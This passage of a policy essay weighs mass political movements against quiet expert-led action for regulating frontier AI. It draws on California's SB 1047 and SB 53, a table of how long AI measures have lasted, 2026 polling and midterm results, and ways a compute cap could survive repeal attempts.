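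Patashnik's work complicates the case for a mass movement. He says public attention often helps a law pass, but he would not use opinion polls from that time to predict whether the law will last. Organized groups matter more in the long run because they know a policy's details and notice small changes to it.

One of Patashnik's warning signs also fits AI safety closely. He expects trouble when a policy spreads its benefits thinly but imposes large, immediate losses on a particular group. A compute cap would slightly reduce everyone's risk of a disaster, but nobody could point to the disaster it had prevented. A few developers would lose billions of dollars and could trace those losses directly to the cap.

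*How long do policy changes matter*, an essay on state referendums, gives a different explanation of why policies last. It reports that people stop thinking about an issue after the vote, and it finds no evidence that a policy creates its own support. If so, a law can survive because nobody tries to reopen the question. That seems less likely for a compute cap, because developers would have a reason to try every year.

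### How SB 1047 failed and SB 53 passed

California has tried to regulate frontier developers twice. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. It would also have let the state sue a developer whose model caused a catastrophe.

The bill's sponsors were nonprofits, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 employees of AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it or lobbied to change it. So did several Democratic members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then wrote that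 the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Both houses passed SB 1047 by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, even if people used them for harmless purposes, and left out smaller models that might be just as dangerous. The legislature, which has not overridden a veto in more than 40 years, did not try to override this one.

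Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. The group recommended more transparency, and Wiener used its report to expand SB 53, a narrower bill he had introduced in early 2025. The final version left out the audits, the shutdown requirement and the special liability for catastrophes. Trade groups still objected, but Anthropic endorsed the bill and the largest opponents fought it less openly. Newsom signed it a year after vetoing SB 1047.

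The famous bill, SB 1047, failed, while the more modest SB 53, which followed an expert report, became law. Supporters of quiet action can fairly cite this, but the two bills required very different things. SB 53 mainly made developers publish and follow plans of a kind that the major companies already had. The outcome fits Culpepper's theory well, since the industry defeated the more demanding bill and could accept the other.

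The defeat of SB 1047 is also weak evidence about mass politics, because its supporters never had a mass movement. Actors and scientists can attract news coverage without making a governor fear the voters. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes AI as an issue that affected almost nobody's vote in the election held five weeks after the veto.

### How long AI measures have lasted

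The record runs from October 2023 to December 5, 2026.

| Measure | Form | Start | End | Time in effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Executive order | October 30, 2023 | January 20, 2025 | Almost 15 months |
| First testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary agreement | August 2024 | Continuing, after renegotiation | 27 months |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Agency rule | January 2025 | May 2025, when BIS stopped enforcing it | 4 months, though most companies never had to comply |
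| June 2026 order against Anthropic | Letter to one company | June 12, 2026 | June 30, 2026 | 18 days |
| California's SB 53 | State statute | January 2026 | Continuing | 11 months |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | State statute | January 1, 2027 | Not yet in effect | None |

A new administration can easily end its predecessor's measures, as happened with Biden's order and the Diffusion Rule. Officials withdrew the June order, by contrast, after Anthropic had improved its safeguards, so the order's short duration was not a failure.

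SB 53's survival so far does not show that state statutes last longer. Even with a 5% chance of change or repeal each year, a new program has about a 95% chance of getting through its first 11 months, so SB 53 would probably have survived this long with or without public support. The governor who signed it has also been in office the whole time.

Six rows are also too few to separate the effect of a measure's legal form from the effects of its cost and politics. The testing agreements have lasted longest, although they have the weakest legal form in the table. They let a developer refuse, so developers had little reason to fight them. They also attracted much less attention than Biden's order, which Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal. A fairer test would follow several measures of similar cost through more than one change of government.

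### What voters want, and how strongly

Polls show broad concern about AI, but very few people rank it as their top concern. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, and Ortutay and Sanders report the AP-NORC results. Hashim and colleagues report the two October polls. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports the result from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm.

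| Poll in 2026 | Who answered | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September | US adults | The speed of AI development | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |
| AP-NORC, September | US adults | Whether the government should ensure that AI stays under human control | About 80% "extremely" or "very" important |
| New York Times/Siena, October | Voters | The "most important" issue in deciding their vote | Less than 0.5% named AI or data centers |
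| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Voters | "The most important problem facing the US today" | 3% chose AI |
| Cygnal, after the election | Voters | What drove their vote | 1% AI |

None of these questions was about a particular law. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might want a pause, a tax on data centers or simply slower change at work.

Public support for stopping AI development in polls depends heavily on what would be stopped. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It reported that 64% wanted developers to prove superhuman AI safe and controllable before building it, or never to build it. A halt to all large training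 runs would be broader, because it would also delay models that are far from superhuman.

A small group of committed voters can still matter. Hashim and colleagues quote Brad Carson, who leads Public First, a network of pro-AI-safety campaign groups, as saying that politics is about "stitching together intense voters". They compare AI with gun safety and abortion, which can swing elections even though most voters have never ranked them among their top five issues. The movements around those issues have had decades to build organizations and find their voters, while the AI safety movement has only started.

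### What the November 2026 midterms showed

The clearest evidence that voters would act on their concerns came from local ballots. Mills reports that opponents of data center development won 40 of 41 local contests. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) adds that big majorities of voters opposed new data centers in their own community. These results show that people will vote against a data center near them, but not whether they would support audits or a compute cap.

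It is much harder to say how much AI contributed to the Democrats' victory in Congress. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised an immediate moratorium on new data centers and defeated the sitting governor, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). But Democrats won across the country that night, and *The Trump obliteration* (Allen, 2026) reports that the Associated Press credited voters' frustration with Trump. Democrats who talked about data centers might therefore have won even if they hadn't raised the issue.

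Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that a majority of voters called data centers a top issue, while only 1% of Cygnal's respondents said AI drove their vote. These exit poll results can both be true, because a voter can have several top issues but usually has only one main reason for choosing a candidate. Data centers also raise worries about electricity bills and land that are unrelated to whether a model is safe.

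The AI industry's campaign spending is an equally poor guide. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) reports that crypto and AI groups together spent $250 million, and that most of their spending in competitive races went to losing candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan 2026) found that most Republicans with AI industry backing lost, but most Republicans in close races did badly regardless of who paid for their advertising.

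The primaries had gone better for the industry. The two main AI networks, one on each side of the debate, spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature. Bores lost in June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), though he said the spending had drawn more attention to AI.

The election could still affect AI law through what politicians believe about it. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers, according to reporting quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less. He predicts that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act will pass in the first months of 2027, and thinks Trump might sign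 it. Under Culpepper's theory, this is plausible even if AI moved few votes, because politicians respond to whether they think voters are watching.

### The costs of attention

Public anger can go to the wrong target. The journalist Casey Newton, whose argument Newsroom America summarizes, warns that developers can move data centers to another state or country, so banning them does not regulate AI. He also notes that years of public anger at social media companies after 2016 never led to meaningful regulation from Congress. Hashim, however, cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned growth in US data center capacity. Such moratoria could slow training, but they would not make any model safer or give officials information about what developers are doing.

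Supporters of mass politics can reply that voters have to start with some issue, such as a local data center. A member of Congress whose district has just rejected one has a reason to look for an AI bill to support. Whether that bill protects people from dangerous models will depend on which proposals safety groups and experts have ready by then.

Attention may also divide the parties. In AP-NORC's September poll, neither party had much of an advantage on AI. After the midterms, the advocacy group Climate Power published a poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage over Republicans on AI data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). The polls asked about different subjects, and Climate Power had an interest in the result, so the difference between them does not prove that voters moved toward the Democrats.

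There are also signs that the division can be avoided. Hashim and colleagues report that a Trump-backed group attacked Democrats over their own links to data centers. In September, Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Senator Bernie Sanders both appeared at an event supporting human control of AI. A new federal statute would need some Republican votes in the Senate anyway, which should make it less likely to be repealed than a law Democrats passed alone.

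A law written to satisfy angry voters may be badly drafted. Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, for example, has a clear message but would be hard to enforce. Supporters can answer that public pressure gives legislators a reason to pass a law, and specialists can still choose its thresholds.

AP-NORC's results suggest that the public is less interested in racing than its leaders are, which is some evidence against the fear of louder calls to win a race. About eight in ten adults called human control of AI extremely or very important, but fewer than half said that about competing with China. Those answers could change after a dramatic Chinese breakthrough. For now, they show more public support for a politician who favors a slowdown than Johnson's remark implies.

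### The costs of acting without it

Industry capture is the risk that Culpepper's work explains best. He argues that governments favor business when they hand an issue to expert committees, because companies employ or appoint many of the experts. The White House's framework for testing models shows how this could happen in AI. Officials worked out the details with the largest developers and kept the text secret, so voters and smaller companies could not see what the developers had gained.

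Advocates of quiet action can reply that officials need the companies' knowledge and that companies rarely agree on everything. Culpepper describes how large British banks stopped defending their common interests and began to protect their own businesses once it was clear the government would impose strict reforms. California's developers divided in a similar way over SB 53. But in Britain, public anger after the financial crisis had helped make strict reform look certain.

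Officials may also use quiet powers arbitrarily. The Center for American Progress objects to licensing in practice mainly because it could lead to favoritism. Public attention would make favoritism riskier for officials but would not prevent it. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told Roll Call that he was glad the administration was testing models informally but wanted to "put a little more process around it". Someone can therefore approve of the informal testing and still want Congress to write it into law.

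The last drawback of quiet action is that it is easy to reverse. Its supporters can point out that the testing agreements have outlasted the president who was in office when they began. Critics can answer that nobody had much reason to end them. If the agreements had let officials stop a release, developers would have asked the new administration to cancel them, and officials could have done so without explaining themselves to many voters.

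### Who would defend a compute cap?

A duty to report incidents can probably survive with little public attention once it is law, though a compute cap would need much more. Reporting takes up a few employees' time, and a developer would look bad if it campaigned for the right to hide accidents.

Suppose that a serious AI accident in 2027 leads Congress to ban training runs above 10^26 FLOP. By 2029 the accident is no longer in the news, and developers and a new president want the ban lifted. If the Senate still requires 60 votes to end debate, 41 senators can block a repeal. But Congress could instead put a clause in a spending bill that stops officials from enforcing the ban, and senators might accept it to avoid a government shutdown. The president could also appoint officials who grant generous exemptions. Either method would be what Patashnik calls smothering, and most voters would never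 hear about it.

A mass movement could deter Congress from openly repealing the ban, but it would have trouble tracking every exemption. Organizations with paid staff and a direct interest in the ban are better suited to that work. Congress could help create them in the law itself, for example by requiring licensed inspectors, whose businesses would then depend on the ban. It could also let state attorneys general sue developers that exceed the limit, so that a federal administration friendly to developers could not stop all enforcement.

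Congress could also make the benefits easier to see. Business of Government describes how Congress repealed a 1988 Medicare reform after elderly people protested against paying premiums immediately for benefits they would receive later. A cap has the same weakness, since its costs start immediately and its main benefit is preventing a future disaster. Regular public reports on inspectors' findings would give voters at least some evidence that the cap was having an effect.

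Even some developers might come to defend the cap. Suppose one developer, Alder, has 100,000 chips and another, Birch, has a million. The cap would stop both from training larger models, but if lifting it would mainly help Birch, Alder might prefer to keep it.
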